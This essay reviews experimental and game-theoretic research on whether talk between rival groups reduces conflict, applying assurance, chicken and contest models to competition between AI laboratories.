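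The payoffs don't explain the difference, because Charness repeated the Manchester game with his own procedure and both players were careful in 84 per cent of pairings. He suggests that simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret than a message from one side, that a written note may be more credible than a computer message, or that the students may have had different expectations of one another, but he reaches no firm conclusion. Talk increased mutual care in both places, by about 13 percentage points in one and about 70 in the other, so its effect between companies is hard to predict.

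Charness also tested Farrell's point about timing, using the middle version of the game. When senders had to choose their move before writing the note, mutual care fell from 88 to 38 per cent. Senders still promised care 82 per cent of the time, but only 57 per cent of those promises matched the move they had already made. Of the six groups, two were careful almost throughout, two soon raced almost all the time, and two remained mixed. A laboratory that promises restraint after it has started training its next model is in a similar position, and its rivals have more reason to doubt the promise than if the laboratory were still deciding.

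### How a small suspicion spreads

Unlike the players in these experiments, laboratories don't know each other's payoffs. Each may suspect that its rival is greedy, meaning that it would race even if sure that everyone else would be careful. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that even a slight suspicion of this kind can lead everyone to race, and that talk can sometimes prevent it.

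In the model, two states decide whether to build new weapons. Applied to two laboratories, it gives each of them 0 if both are careful. A laboratory that races loses c, which could include its share of the danger, and gains μ if its rival is careful. A laboratory that is careful while its rival races loses d. Each laboratory knows its own c, but knows only how likely each value of c is for its rival. A laboratory with c below μ is greedy, and one with c between μ and d has the preferences of an assurance game.

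If a laboratory thinks its rival will race with probability q, it does better by racing when

c < (1 − q)μ + qd.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that costs are spread evenly between 0 and 100, μ is 5 and d is 120. Five per cent of laboratories are then greedy and certain to race. The other laboratories know this, so any with a cost below 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 120, or 10.75, will race as a precaution. The probability of facing a racing rival is therefore almost 11 per cent, which raises the cost below which a laboratory races to about 17. Repeating the calculation raises this threshold to 25, 34 and 44, and it passes 100 in the ninth round. Every laboratory then races, although 95 per cent of them would have preferred mutual care.

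Baliga and Sjöström prove that this is the only equilibrium whenever, for every cost c, the proportion of laboratories with costs below c is at least c/d. The spread can stop early if few laboratories have low costs. For example, if the proportion with costs below c were (c/100)², there would also be an equilibrium in which fewer than 0.3 per cent of laboratories raced.

The spiral also occurs only if both sides distrust each other. If everyone knew one laboratory's cost, and it was at least 10.75 in the original example, that laboratory could safely be careful, and so could a rival that was not greedy. But a laboratory could hardly prove its cost just by stating it, which is one reason to consider costly signals.

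### How an exchange of messages can stop it

Now suppose that both laboratories send a message, either conciliatory or aggressive, before they choose. Baliga and Sjöström prove that everyone would still race if laboratories with low costs were expected to send the aggressive message and the others the conciliatory one. An aggressive message would warn the rival to race, so laboratories with low costs would rather pose as conciliatory.

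They find a less obvious arrangement that works, which divides laboratories into three groups they call very tough, fairly tough and normal. With the numbers above, their equations give the following result.

| Group | Share | Message | Choice afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough (cost below 21) | 21% | Conciliatory | Races |
| Fairly tough (21 to 36) | 15% | Aggressive | Careful if the rival was aggressive too, otherwise races |
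| Normal (above 36) | 64% | Conciliatory | Careful if the rival was conciliatory too, otherwise races |

No laboratory gains by sending a different message. A very tough laboratory wants its rival to be careful. A conciliatory message achieves this with the 64 per cent of rivals that are normal, while an aggressive one would work only on the 15 per cent that are fairly tough. A normal laboratory would end up in more races if it sounded aggressive. A fairly tough laboratory cares most about making the same choice as its rival, and the aggressive message guarantees that. It dislikes racing too little to risk being careful alone, but too much to race against every rival.

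After two conciliatory messages, a normal laboratory knows that its rival is either normal or very tough. This rules out the fairly tough laboratories, through which fear would otherwise spread. The normal laboratory now puts the chance of a race at about 25 per cent. By the earlier formula, a laboratory would then race only if its cost were below about 33.5. All normal laboratories have costs above 36, so they stay careful.

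The paper's main result is that the probability of an arms race falls towards zero as greedy players become rarer. In this example, greedy laboratories have to be very rare before the probability gets close to zero. The table shows three values of μ, each with a different share of greedy laboratories. Without talk, both laboratories would always race in all three cases.

| Greedy laboratories | Both careful | Only one races | Both race |
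|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43% | 27% | 30% |
| 1% | 63% | 24% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 85% | 12% | 3% |

In the middle column, very tough laboratories take advantage of normal ones. Baliga and Sjöström show that any exchange of messages that sometimes prevents a race must allow this to happen, because a greedy player will never reveal itself. Every type still expects to do better than it would without talk. As a historical example of such exploitation, they cite the 1935 naval accord with Britain that limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British one, which Hitler signed without intending to respect it. By contrast, they suggest that the United States and the Soviet Union may both have been sincere when they signed the test ban treaty of 1963.

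Real laboratories might not find this arrangement. It requires them to respond to mutual threats by holding back, but to race when one sends a threat and the other a friendly message. This is hard to reconcile with Farrell and Rabin's view that people start from the literal meaning of a message and then ask whether it is credible. The model also has other equilibria. In one, the players ignore all messages and race. In another, both are careful only about half the time, even when greedy players are extremely rare.

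### More greed and more rivals

The arrangement breaks down quickly as greed becomes more common. In the example, the equations have no solution once more than about 8 per cent of laboratories are greedy. If the loss from being left behind is 150 instead of 120, the limit is below 6 per cent. The limit is higher in the simple assurance game, but if more than a third of possible rivals are greedy, p can't reach two-thirds even when all the others are careful. Baliga and Sjöström warn that their results on talk don't apply where moving first brings a large advantage, because the players are then probably in a prisoner's dilemma. Whether a costless message can be believed therefore depends largely on how much a laboratory would gain by reaching the most advanced systems before a careful rival.

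Their model has only two players, and adding more makes care harder to sustain. Suppose a laboratory benefits from care only if all its rivals are careful, and that one racing rival does as much damage as several. It then has to be two-thirds sure that every rival will be careful. If rivals choose independently, it needs to be about 82 per cent sure of each when there are two, and about 90 per cent sure of each when there are four. More rivals also make it more likely that at least one is greedy. With four rivals, each with a 5 per cent chance of being greedy, that probability is almost 19 per cent. Group size also mattered in experiments by Van Huyck and colleagues, cited by Charness, in which small fixed groups settled on the best outcome and large groups failed to.

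Baliga and Sjöström also assume that the two players' costs are independent. This is doubtful for laboratories, which read the same research on the dangers of AI and sell to similar customers. Later work that the paper cites finds the same kind of result when costs are related, so the spiral of fear would probably still occur, but the paper doesn't show that talk would still stop it.

The model also assumes that every player would rather race than be careful alone, however high its cost of racing. This is too pessimistic if laboratories take catastrophe seriously. If costs in the example ran up to 150 and the loss from being left behind stayed at 120, a fifth of laboratories would hold back even if they were certain that their rival would race. Fear would then stop spreading after about 14 per cent of laboratories had decided to race, even without messages.

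In other models of the same problem, talk helps less. In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, Acharya and Ramsay (2013) study how states can fail to cooperate even when their misperceptions of each other are minor. In many of the situations they consider, talking beforehand doesn't enable the states to cooperate.

### When a third party does the talking

Cheap talk can also start a conflict. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) adds an outsider, called an extremist, who sends a public message before the two players choose. According to *a strategy for peace*, Kellogg Insight's account of their research, the idea came out of discussions about the September 11 attacks and the Iraq war.

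The extremist's influence depends on the game. Where each side becomes more aggressive if it expects the other to be aggressive, as in the assurance game, an extremist who wants conflict can make both sides more aggressive and leave both worse off. An earlier version of the paper calls this a ["fear-spiral"]. The two-thirds threshold shows how this might happen between laboratories. Suppose each is 70 per cent sure that the other will be careful, and an investor or politician announces that one of them is secretly racing. If the announcement lowers the other laboratory's confidence to 60 per cent, it will race. The accused laboratory heard the same announcement and can expect this response, so it has a reason to race even though it knows the accusation is false.

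An outside extremist who wants peace has no such influence in the assurance game. Baliga and Sjöström find that such an extremist can affect behaviour only where each side backs down if it expects the other to be aggressive, as in the chicken game. Even there, the extremist's message makes one side more conciliatory and the other more aggressive.

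## What happens when competing groups talk to each other

In the experiments on Aumann's objection, each student spoke for one person and could keep a promise by doing what he or she had said. A laboratory's promise depends on many people, some of whom may never have agreed to it. A few experiments come closer to the laboratories' position by letting groups talk to their rivals before deciding how hard to fight. Yu and Zheng (2025) point out in *Revenge or collusion?* that researchers have rarely studied ways of resolving conflict in contests between groups, as opposed to individuals.

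### When two groups meet before a fight

*The effect of between-group communication on conflict resolution* (Bornstein and Gilula, 2002), an earlier version of the study of assurance and chicken games mentioned above, set groups of three players against each other. Each group discussed the game in private, met the other group for a joint discussion, and then talked in private again. Each player then decided individually whether to contribute to their group's effort against the other group.

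Contributing in this experiment corresponds to racing. In the assurance game, where the only motive to contribute is fear, nobody did, which was the best outcome for both sides. In the chicken game, where the only motive is greed, 78 per cent of the players contributed. The groups usually failed to agree that one of them would give way. When one group yields, at most half of the players in that pair contribute, so for the overall rate to reach 78 per cent, members of both groups must have contributed in more than half of the pairs.

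The payoffs given earlier for two laboratories suggest why talk might work so differently in the two games. In the chicken game, if laboratory A believes B will be careful with probability p, being careful is worth 4p + (1 − p) to A and racing is worth 5p, so A should race when p is above one half. Suppose A's estimate of p starts at 0.4. Being careful is then worth 2.2 and racing 2.0, so A is careful. If B promises to be careful and A's estimate rises to 0.8, being careful is worth 3.4 and racing 4.0, so A races. In the assurance game, the same promise would have raised A's estimate above the two-thirds A needs to be careful.

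In a game of chicken, a laboratory gains more from a believable threat to race. If laboratory B convinces laboratory A that it will race whatever A does, A does better to hold back. But A can make the same threat, and if neither believes the other, both race.

Bornstein and Gilula conclude that communication between groups is very effective against mutual fear and practically useless against mutual greed. Their results support only part of that, because both figures come from groups that had talked, and the abstract reports no groups that played in silence. Some groups in the assurance game might have held back anyway, so it's unclear how much of the peace was due to talk. Talk may also have reduced contributions in the chicken game if, say, 95 per cent of players would have contributed without it. And because each group also talked in private before and after the meeting, the results don't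 separate the effect of the meeting from that of the private discussions.

An earlier experiment by Bornstein and colleagues compared the same two types of game with and without discussion inside each team. It is the nearest thing to a baseline, but subtracting the results of one experiment from those of another would be risky. The later study does establish a large difference between the games after identical conversations, so a meeting between rivals evidently doesn't calm every conflict.

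Repetition might help groups cooperate in chicken, because a group that yields in one round can ask for something in return in a later one. In *Cooperation in Intergroup, N-Person and Two-Person Games of Chicken*, Bornstein, Budescu and Zamir had people play the game repeatedly, and before each round the players could signal whether they intended to cooperate. Some played in two teams of two, some one against one, and some as four individuals without teams. In the team version, a team won if it competed while the other yielded. Winning benefited every member of the team, so each player also had a reason to leave the competing to a teammate.

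The players in teams cooperated considerably less than either the pairs or the four individuals. Four individuals face a coordination problem of the same size as two teams of two, so Bornstein, Budescu and Zamir attribute most of the competitiveness to the structure of the conflict rather than the number of players. Because every version of the game included the signalling period, the experiment can't isolate the effect of signals. It shows only that signals and repetition together did not offset the effect of dividing players into teams.

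### The group contest

In the games above, players choose only whether to fight. In a group contest they also choose how much to spend on fighting. A group's chance of winning is its share of the total effort:

P(A wins) = X / (X + Y),

where X is the effort of group A and Y the effort of group B. In an example that Yu and Zheng use, one side buys 150 tokens and the other 100, so the first wins with probability 150/250, or 60 per cent. Neither side gets its tokens back.

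The formula also gives how much a group would spend if it acted as one player. An extra token raises A's chance of winning by Y/(X + Y)². If the prize is worth V, A gains by buying more tokens until V × Y/(X + Y)² falls to 1, the cost of a token. When both groups do this, each spends V/4. With a prize of 100, each spends 25 and has an even chance of winning, the same chance as if both had spent 1. Laboratories that hire more people and buy more chips to keep up with each other may be in a similar position, except that some of their spending produces something useful.

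*Communication and Efficiency in Competitive Coordination Games* (Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang, 2012) used a version of this contest in which a group's effort equals the lowest amount any member spends. This rule represents teamwork in which one bad part ruins the whole, as can happen in research and development. Each group had three members, and every member of the winning group received 60 francs, an experimental currency. If both groups' effort was zero, each had an even chance of winning.

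Under this rule, both groups can keep spending nothing as long as their members act alone. If everyone spends nothing, each member expects 30 francs. A member who alone spends 10 francs loses them, because the group's effort stays at zero. But if all three members agree to spend 1 franc each, they beat the other group for certain and get 59 francs each. In theory, groups that can't talk may settle on any effort between 0 and 15 francs per member, while groups whose members coordinate should spend 15 each, a quarter of the prize.

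*Asymmetric and Endogenous Within-Group Communication in Competitive Coordination Games* (Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang, 2015) reprints results from an experiment in which pairs of student groups competed for 30 rounds. In eight pairs, students could not talk. In another eight, members of each group could chat among themselves for 60 seconds before each round. Each student had 60 francs per round, worth two dollars, to spend on the competition or keep. Students spent 11.18 francs on average without talk and 20.13 francs with it, and their average payoff fell from 18.82 francs to 9.87. Talking did help group members coordinate, since the amount they spent above their group's minimum, which achieved nothing, fell from 2.89 francs to 1.27. But the groups used that coordination to compete harder.

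Talk between the groups had the opposite effect, making competition less destructive and raising payoffs. One of the two groups always wins, so the average payoff is 30 francs minus average spending. Payoffs above 18.82 francs therefore mean the students spent less than 11.18 francs on average.

Leibbrandt and Sääksvuori (2012), in *Communication in intergroup conflicts*, found the same pattern in another contest that groups played for a fixed number of rounds. Groups whose members could talk only among themselves spent significantly more on the conflict than groups that could not talk at all. When members could talk openly with both their own group and the rival, groups spent significantly less than those that could not talk. The open condition added contact with the rival to discussion within the group, so this contact must have more than offset the extra aggression that private discussion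 produced.

### When some of the effort is useful

All spending in these contests is a loss to the two groups combined. Laboratories also produce medicines, software and research when they compete, so the best amount of effort is above zero. *Communication, cooperation and collusion in team tournaments* (Sutter and Strassmair, 2007) studied a contest in which effort was also productive. Two teams of three students at the University of Innsbruck competed for ten rounds, and each student chose an effort e between 0 and 100, at a cost of e²/100. A team's output was the sum of its members' efforts plus a random amount between −40 and 40. Each team earned 1.5 points per unit of output, which its members shared equally, and the team with the lower output paid 90 points to the other.

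If all six students choose the same effort e, the payments between teams cancel out on average and each student expects to earn 1.5e − e²/100, which is highest at an effort of 75. Students who care only about their own earnings should choose 62.5, because they keep only a third of what they produce for the team. Students who care only about their own team's earnings should choose the maximum of 100.

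Sutter and Strassmair varied who could chat before each round. Average effort was 58 without chat, 89 when students could chat only with their own team, and 76 when every message went to both teams. The last figure is almost exactly the best level for all six students together. By the formula, if all six chose the average effort, each would expect about 53 points without chat, 54 with private chat and 56 with open chat. The differences are small because moderate excess effort in this game reduces points only slightly.

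The average does not show how much conflict there was. With open talk, 31 per cent of choices were still the maximum of 100, and only 8 per cent were within 2.5 points of the ideal 75. Some students urged their teammates to keep their numbers secret, even though the other team could read the chat. But in a questionnaire, 80 per cent of those with open talk said they had tried to cooperate with the other team.

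In another condition, each student could chat with only one member of the rival team and not with their own teammates. Average effort was 60, about the same as with no chat. The paired students spent much of their time complaining about their own teammates, and nothing they wrote had a significant effect on effort. Even a sincere agreement between them would not have bound either team. Contacts between individual researchers at rival laboratories, for instance at a conference, may be just as ineffective if neither can influence a release date. People with more authority might do better, although in *Let's (Not) Escalate This! Leadership and Communication in a Group Contest* (2025), talk between leaders reduced spending only when they led by example.

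The condition closest to real laboratories is probably the one in which students could send each message either to their own team or to everybody. They used the private channel in every round but the open one in only 46 per cent of rounds, often just to say hello. Somebody proposed lying to the other team in 8 per cent of the chats, and effort was higher when this happened. Average effort was 81, between the results for private and open talk. A shared channel is evidently not enough if rivals can also plan against each other in private.

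The table compares average spending or effort per member in the three experiments.

| Experiment | No talk | Talk only within each group | Talk that reaches the whole rival group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cason and colleagues | 11.2 | 20.1 | Below 11.2 |
| Leibbrandt and Sääksvuori | Middle | Highest | Lowest |
| Sutter and Strassmair | 58.1 | 89.3 | 75.8 |

Colleagues at a laboratory talk to one another all day, so complete silence is unrealistic and the useful comparison is between the last two columns. In all three experiments, the groups fought less hard when their talk reached the rival, and in Innsbruck the drop was about 15 per cent. Whether talk across groups also reduces effort compared with no talk depends on the game. In Innsbruck it did not, but effort below the no-talk level would not have been better for the students.

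### Taking turns

The groups that Leibbrandt and Sääksvuori studied avoided conflict by taking turns at winning. Sutter and Strassmair found that teams put in significantly less effort when somebody used a chat that both teams could read to propose taking turns. This is only a correlation, since teams already inclined to cooperate may have been more likely to propose it.

In the contest for 60 francs, groups can save money by taking turns winning. If each member of one group spends 1 franc, the other group spends nothing, and the groups swap roles after every round, a member gets 59 francs in one round and 0 in the next. The average of 29.5 francs per round is almost the 30 francs that a perfect peace would yield, and much more than the 18.82 francs that students earned without talk.

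The group whose turn it is to lose can cheat. If its members spend 7 francs each while the other group's members spend 1, they win with probability 7/8 and expect 45.5 francs each instead of nothing. They hold back because they expect the other group to give way in the next round if they give way in this one. Talking can establish whose turn it is, but a group due to lose in the final round has no later round to gain from, so it has no such reason to give way.

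Taking turns isn't attractive in every game either. With the payoffs given earlier, two laboratories that alternate in the chicken game get 5 and 1, an average of 3 each, which is better than the 0 from mutual racing but worse than the 4 from mutual care. In the prisoner's dilemma they average 2.5, slightly more than the 2 from racing. In the assurance game they average 1.5, less than they get by racing. Alternation therefore makes most sense where one laboratory has to win and the rivals are competing over which one.

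It isn't obvious what laboratories could take turns at, but release dates are one possibility. If laboratory A releases its new model in spring and B waits until autumn, B can test its model for longer without worrying that another release by A will overtake it during the summer. They could also alternate in getting early access to scarce chips, or in leading a research project that they fund together. These rewards recur, and a laboratory can survive missing one. Cheating on a release date is also easy to detect, because rivals can see who has launched a product.

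But a laboratory might not use the extra time for testing. In the contests, a group that waits keeps the money it would have spent, whereas a laboratory that waits its turn to release a model can go on training more capable ones in secret. In that case, an agreement on release dates would delay public releases without slowing the race to build more capable models. Competitors who agree on release dates may also violate antitrust law.

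The greatest prize, a system that decides the race, may be won only once. Suppose that two laboratories take turns, and that each turn has a probability h of producing such a system for the laboratory whose turn it is. The laboratory that goes first then wins with probability 1/(2 − h). This is about 53 per cent if h is 10 per cent, so going second is only a small disadvantage, but it rises to about 67 per cent if h is 50 per cent. Laboratories that think a decisive breakthrough is many releases away could therefore share turns fairly, but as they come to think it is near, they will compete over who goes first.

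Companies can also cooperate on how they compete without deciding the outcome. Sutter and Strassmair describe research by Genesove and Mullin on the meetings of the Sugar Institute, a cartel of American sugar companies between the two world wars. The written records show that the companies colluded by making their business practices more specific and uniform, not by fixing prices. For laboratories, the equivalent might be a common way of testing models before release. Rivals can check a specific practice more easily than a general intention to hold back.

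### Why groups may gain less from talk than individuals

Even when two chief executives talk privately, each acts for an organisation. This matters because, as mentioned earlier, groups tend to compete harder than individuals. Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues confirmed this in *Beyond the Group Mind*, a review of 130 comparisons, all from situations where the sides had reasons both to cooperate and to compete.

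Wolf, Insko and colleagues (2008) acknowledge in *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity in the domain of correspondent outcomes* that most of this research used the prisoner's dilemma, and they extend it to chicken and two other games. In the repeated chicken experiment with teams of two, dividing people into teams also made them less cooperative, even though all of them could signal their intentions.

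Psychologists have proposed two kinds of explanation. One is that groups feel more fear and greed than individuals do. People expect a group to be aggressive and prepare for it, and members encourage one another to take advantage of a rival. The other is that discussion inside a group helps its members understand the game, including the incentive to race in a prisoner's dilemma. On the whole, the evidence fits fear and greed better.

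If that explanation is right, groups should also gain less than individuals do from talking to each other. Their greater distrust makes them less likely to believe a promise, and their greater greed makes them more likely to exploit the side that made it when they do believe it. Talk can still help groups, as it did in the contests.

Sutter and Strassmair cite an experiment by Harbring in which two individuals each chose a costly level of effort, and the one who chose more won a prize. When the two could exchange messages first, they chose only about a quarter of the effort chosen without messages. None of the team conditions in Innsbruck produced a fall that large. The games differ too much for a direct comparison, however, because the Innsbruck teams had good reasons to exert themselves, while Harbring's players were wasting effort from their own point of view.

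The two explanations have different implications for who should attend talks between laboratories. If fear and greed are the problem, a chief executive who returns with an agreement may find that colleagues suspect the rival of cheating, or see a chance to get ahead while it holds back. They can see breaking a promise to a competitor as loyalty to their own company. It might then help to bring more of them to the meeting, as Bornstein and Gilula did with all six players. If the problem is that discussion makes the incentives clearer, bringing more people would not help in a prisoner's dilemma, because they would only see more clearly that racing is to their laboratory's advantage.

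### From student groups to laboratories

The participants in these experiments played for small sums. The American students in the 30-round contests earned about 21 dollars on average, and those in Innsbruck earned 13.70 euros. Someone who wrongly trusted a rival lost only a few francs. A laboratory that waits when its rival doesn't may lose customers, staff or its next round of investment, so greed and fear could both be stronger outside the experiments. Laboratories can also talk for far longer than the one or eight minutes participants had, and may understand one another's position better than students who have just read the instructions.

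In the contests with chat, each group faced the same rival throughout and knew how many rounds there would be. Laboratories also compete with the same rivals for years, but there are more than two of them and new ones keep appearing. If five laboratories took turns, each would have to wait for four others, and a newcomer outside the arrangement could spoil it. Laboratories also don't know which round will be the last, which should make cooperation easier to sustain than it was for students who knew when the contest would end.

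The students also had better information than laboratories, which have no quick way to check on a rival's training. In the contest for 60 francs, they learned both groups' effort after every round. In Innsbruck they learned the rival team's output, which was a reasonable guide to its effort. A group could find out within minutes whether its rival had done what it said it would.

Conversations in the experiments were more restricted than those between AI laboratories. The chats were anonymous, and Sutter and Strassmair forbade threats and payments after the experiment. The laboratories' chief executives know one another, sometimes as former colleagues or enemies. They can offer a rival a contract or threaten to hire away its staff. Anonymity probably makes promises easier to break, but a history of personal hostility could be worse.

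None of these contests included a catastrophe. A group could at most take the prize from its rival, and competing harder never put the group itself in danger. A shared danger could make talk between groups more effective than it was among the students. In the contest for 60 francs, a group that breaks a perfect peace raises its members' expected payoff from 30 francs to 59. If any spending on the fight also exposed both groups to a disaster that cost each member more than 29 francs on average, breaking the peace would lower that payoff instead. The groups would then fight only out of fear, as in the assurance game where Bornstein and Gilula's players all held back. This would apply only to groups that believed the danger was that large.

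## Talk inside each group and between leaders

People at a laboratory talk to their colleagues every day, but few of them talk to a rival. In the contests described above, groups spent more on fighting each other when members could talk only within their own group. This is probably because internal talk solves two problems. One is free-riding, where a researcher who would benefit from the laboratory's success leaves the extra work to others. The other is poor coordination, where people who would work harder alongside their colleagues hold back because they aren't sure the others will join them. A laboratory that solves these problems gets more done, but it also becomes a stronger competitor, and its rivals may respond by racing harder.

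### A contest in which only one group can talk

Cason and colleagues illustrate this with the contest between two groups of three, in which each member of the winning group receives 60 francs. If everyone spends 8 francs, each group wins half the time, so each member expects 30 francs from the prize, or 22 after subtracting what they spent.

Either group could do better by spending more if its rivals stayed at 8. If every member spends x, each expects 60x/(x + 8) − x, which is highest when x is √(60 × 8) − 8, or about 14. The group then wins 64 per cent of the time, and its members expect about 24 each. No member can achieve this alone, because the lowest spender sets the group's effort. Talking makes it easy for all three to raise their spending together, which would otherwise be risky.

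The group that talks gains about 2 francs per member, and its silent rival loses about 8. If the rival can talk too, it will also raise its effort, and both groups end up spending 15 francs per member. Each group again has an even chance of winning, but its members expect only 15 francs each, compared with 22 at the start and 30 if nobody had spent anything.

In the experiment, eight pairs of groups played in each of three conditions. The table compares the members' average payoffs with the example.

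| Who can talk | Payoff in the example | Payoff in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 22 each | 18.8 each |
| One group | 24 if talking, 14 if silent | 22.7 if talking, 12.0 if silent |
| Both groups | 15 each | 9.9 each |

When only one group could talk, its members spent 14.0 francs on average, while the silent group's members spent 11.3. The talking group also wasted very little. Its members spent only 0.4 francs more than the group's minimum, compared with 2.5 in the silent group. When both groups could talk, their members spent about 20 francs, more than the predicted 15.

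Earnings fell most when both groups could talk. The combined earnings of one member from each group were 37.6 francs when neither group could talk, 34.7 when one could and 19.7 when both could. If the same holds for laboratories, one that becomes better organised gains mainly at its rival's expense, and the larger combined losses come when the rival becomes equally well organised.

### Why groups talk anyway

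Another 72 students, in 12 pairs of groups, could choose whether to talk. They played ten rounds in silence, then each group voted on whether to open its own chat for the next ten rounds, and voted again before the last ten. A group could open its chat only if all three members agreed. Cason and colleagues chose this strict rule because they expected most people to want to talk. Even with this rule, 17 of the 24 groups opened the chat after the first vote and 20 after the second.

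By the second vote, many students had been through the more expensive contests that talk produced, yet only one of the 17 groups with a chat gave it up. That group's members had been spending about 28 francs each per round and had won only 40 per cent of the time.

In the worked example, a group earns more by talking whether its rival stays silent (24 against 22) or talks (15 against 14), yet both groups earn more if both stay silent. The vote is therefore a prisoner's dilemma. Each group could close only its own chat and could not agree with its rival that both would stay silent. The payoffs in the experiment only partly fit this explanation. Against a talking rival, silent groups earned slightly more than talking ones (12.0 against 9.9). The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that staying silent reduced earnings.

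Cason and colleagues therefore suggest other motives for talking. People may simply like to talk, enjoy winning, or care more about beating the rival than about their own earnings. One student told teammates that they might earn 10 francs less but would have a better chance of winning. Silent groups earned far less than talking rivals, so someone who thinks this way would want to talk even if talking did not raise their own group's earnings.

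A laboratory is unlikely to forbid its employees to talk to one another, but it faces a similar choice whenever it could help them work together better, such as by merging two research teams or setting a common deadline. It would find it hard to forgo such improvements in order to slow the race, particularly if its managers value winning for its own sake.

The content of the chats also helps explain the spending. Two coders classified the messages without knowing what the study was testing. Where both groups had a chat from the start, members reached an agreement in 82 per cent of the conversations. They encouraged each other to compete by raising effort in 33 per cent and to lower effort in 23 per cent. Where both groups had voted for the chat, they encouraged raising effort in 38 per cent and lowering it in 19 per cent.

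Allowing for other influences, students in the groups that had a chat from the start spent about 5.7 francs more after talk of competing and about 10.5 francs less after talk of lowering effort. These correlations may not be causal, since students who already wanted to fight probably wrote more about fighting. Still, groups evidently used the chat to organise restraint as well, though less often than to organise a fight.

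### When internal talk leads to peace

In team games, members who have talked with each other mostly act together. Bornstein and colleagues found that the vast majority of teams in their assurance and chicken games chose to compete, and almost all the players went along with their team's decision. The teams reasoned differently in the two games, as we would expect if fear drove them in the assurance game and greed in the chicken game. Acting together makes a team a greater threat to its rival, but it also allows the team to carry out a decision to stop competing.

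Goren and Bornstein ran a 60-round prisoner's dilemma between teams, in which contributing to the team's effort corresponds to racing. In ten pairs of teams, members could talk with their own teammates before every round. In another ten pairs they could not. No team could talk to its rival. Players contributed 63 per cent of the time when teammates could talk and 25 per cent when they could not.

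On average, talk made the conflict much worse, but the average describes few of the pairs well. Among players who couldn't talk, the conflict faded as they gradually learned that contributing didn't pay them personally. The teams that talked fought hard at the beginning, but their later behavior varied. Of the ten pairs, four ended up with almost no one contributing, three with almost everyone contributing, and three somewhere in between.

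The peaceful pairs followed a strict form of conditional cooperation. Members contributed only 4 per cent of the time if nobody on the other team had contributed in the previous round, but 86 per cent of the time if even one rival had. In the pairs that ended in full conflict, members contributed 87 per cent of the time even after a round in which nobody on the other team had contributed, so at least one of the teams was not reciprocating the other's restraint.

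The teams couldn't talk to each other, so they could show that they wanted peace only through their actions. This worked when a team went from three contributors to none in a single round, often staying at none for another round. Smaller steps usually failed. For example, one team went from three contributors to one and its rival did the same, but both eventually returned to full conflict.

Goren and Bornstein explain that a small reduction looks like one member shirking. A team that thinks its rival can no longer act together does best to take advantage, and it has a reason to make peace only if it believes the rival could retaliate. A laboratory that delays one model by a few weeks could have a similar problem, because its competitors may suspect a technical failure or a staff dispute. Unlike the teams, it can tell its competitors why it is waiting. Talk between laboratories may therefore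 be useful even when the action is more persuasive than the talk, because it makes clear that the action is deliberate.

In the recorded discussions, both teams in at least three of the four peaceful pairs said explicitly that everyone would do best if nobody contributed (a recording from the fourth pair was lost). Both teams said so in only one of the other six pairs. Members of the peaceful teams also never worried aloud that a teammate would break ranks. But they expressed about as many competitive feelings towards the rival as the other teams did, so wanting to win didn't prevent them from seeing that peace was best for everyone.

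Ten pairs are too few to show what caused the peace. The researchers sorted the pairs by their earnings in the second half of the game and analysed conversations from the first half, which makes it less likely that the teams were only describing a peace they already had. Still, a team with a more cooperative rival may have found it easier to think of peace.

### Fighting without hatred

In an experiment by Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv, group members who could talk beforehand gave more to their own group but did no more harm to the rival group. *Do Intergroup Conflicts Necessarily Result from Outgroup Hate?* (Mäs and Dijkstra, 2014) describes the experiment, which tested whether people in such conflicts want to hurt the other side. Players could help their own group without affecting the rival, or help it equally while also taking money from the rival. Those who contributed hardly ever chose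 the harmful option. The result is some evidence against the concern that talk within a group might worsen a conflict by turning members against the rival.

This suggests that many people compete because they have no other way to help their own side. Laboratory employees are often in that position, since the same work on a new model helps their colleagues and puts pressure on rivals. Giving them other ways to help, such as working on a safety method that any laboratory could use, might redirect some of that effort.

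Mäs and Dijkstra object that choosing the harmful option in this design is openly spiteful, so hostile players may have avoided it because of how it would look. In their own experiments, contributing always helped one's own group, and they varied only what it did to the other group. Two groups of three played repeatedly, and each person had 10 points per round to keep or contribute. The experimenters doubled each contributed point and shared it among the group's three members. Each contributed point also took 1.5 points from the other group in the version called Conflict, or gave it 1.5 points in the version called Harmony.

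If everyone in Conflict contributes all 10 points, each person receives 20 from their own group, loses 15 to the other, and finishes with 5 instead of the 10 they could have kept. Someone who hates the other group should contribute more in Conflict than in Harmony, because contributing in Conflict harms that group. In the first experiment, people instead contributed less in Conflict, averaging 5.5 points compared with 6.3 in Harmony.

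The second experiment let people send teammates messages of up to 140 characters. In Conflict, the average contribution was 5.9 points without messages and 8.9 with them. A member's average payoff in this game is 10 points minus half the average contribution, so messages reduced it from about 7.1 to 5.5 points. Messages also raised contributions by about 3 points in Harmony, where contributing helped the other group. They evidently made people more willing to work for their own group, regardless of the effect on the other one.

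Mäs and Dijkstra also tested whether talk raised contributions because people who had promised to contribute would feel guilty about letting their teammates down. In another condition, members could only complete a sentence saying how many points they would contribute. If guilt explained the effect of talk, these announcements should have been enough to raise contributions. In Conflict, they raised contributions by about 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. People also gradually stopped doing what they had announced, and by the end they contributed less on average than even the less generous of their two teammates had announced.

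The test doesn't rule out guilt. Only 24 people played Conflict with these standard sentences, and the estimate is too uncertain to exclude an effect of 2 points. Filling in a number may also feel less like making a promise than writing the promise in one's own words. The promises were also made to teammates, so the result is weak evidence about whether a chief executive would feel guilty about breaking a promise to a competitor.

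Only messages praising teammates for their earlier contributions were clearly associated with higher contributions. People contributed about one point more after such praise, or 0.7 points more after controlling for their own previous contribution. But praise was too rare to explain the whole effect of talk, and Mäs and Dijkstra leave the cause open. If encouragement among colleagues is part of the cause, better relations between two laboratories might do little to slow them down, because employees could be working hard to support their colleagues rather than to beat the other laboratory.

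Some conflicts do begin with hostility, and then talk within a group can make it worse. *Steeling Ourselves* (Greijdanus, Postmes and colleagues, 2015) studied students in Groningen, who know that many of the city's other residents regard them as noisy and untidy. Some students discussed the relationship in small groups, while others thought about it alone. Those who talked in groups and expected to meet the residents face to face spoke more about hostile encounters. They came to identify more strongly with other students, and their view of the relationship hardened. Other students who listened to recordings of these discussions felt more anxious discomfort than those who heard groups that did not expect a meeting.

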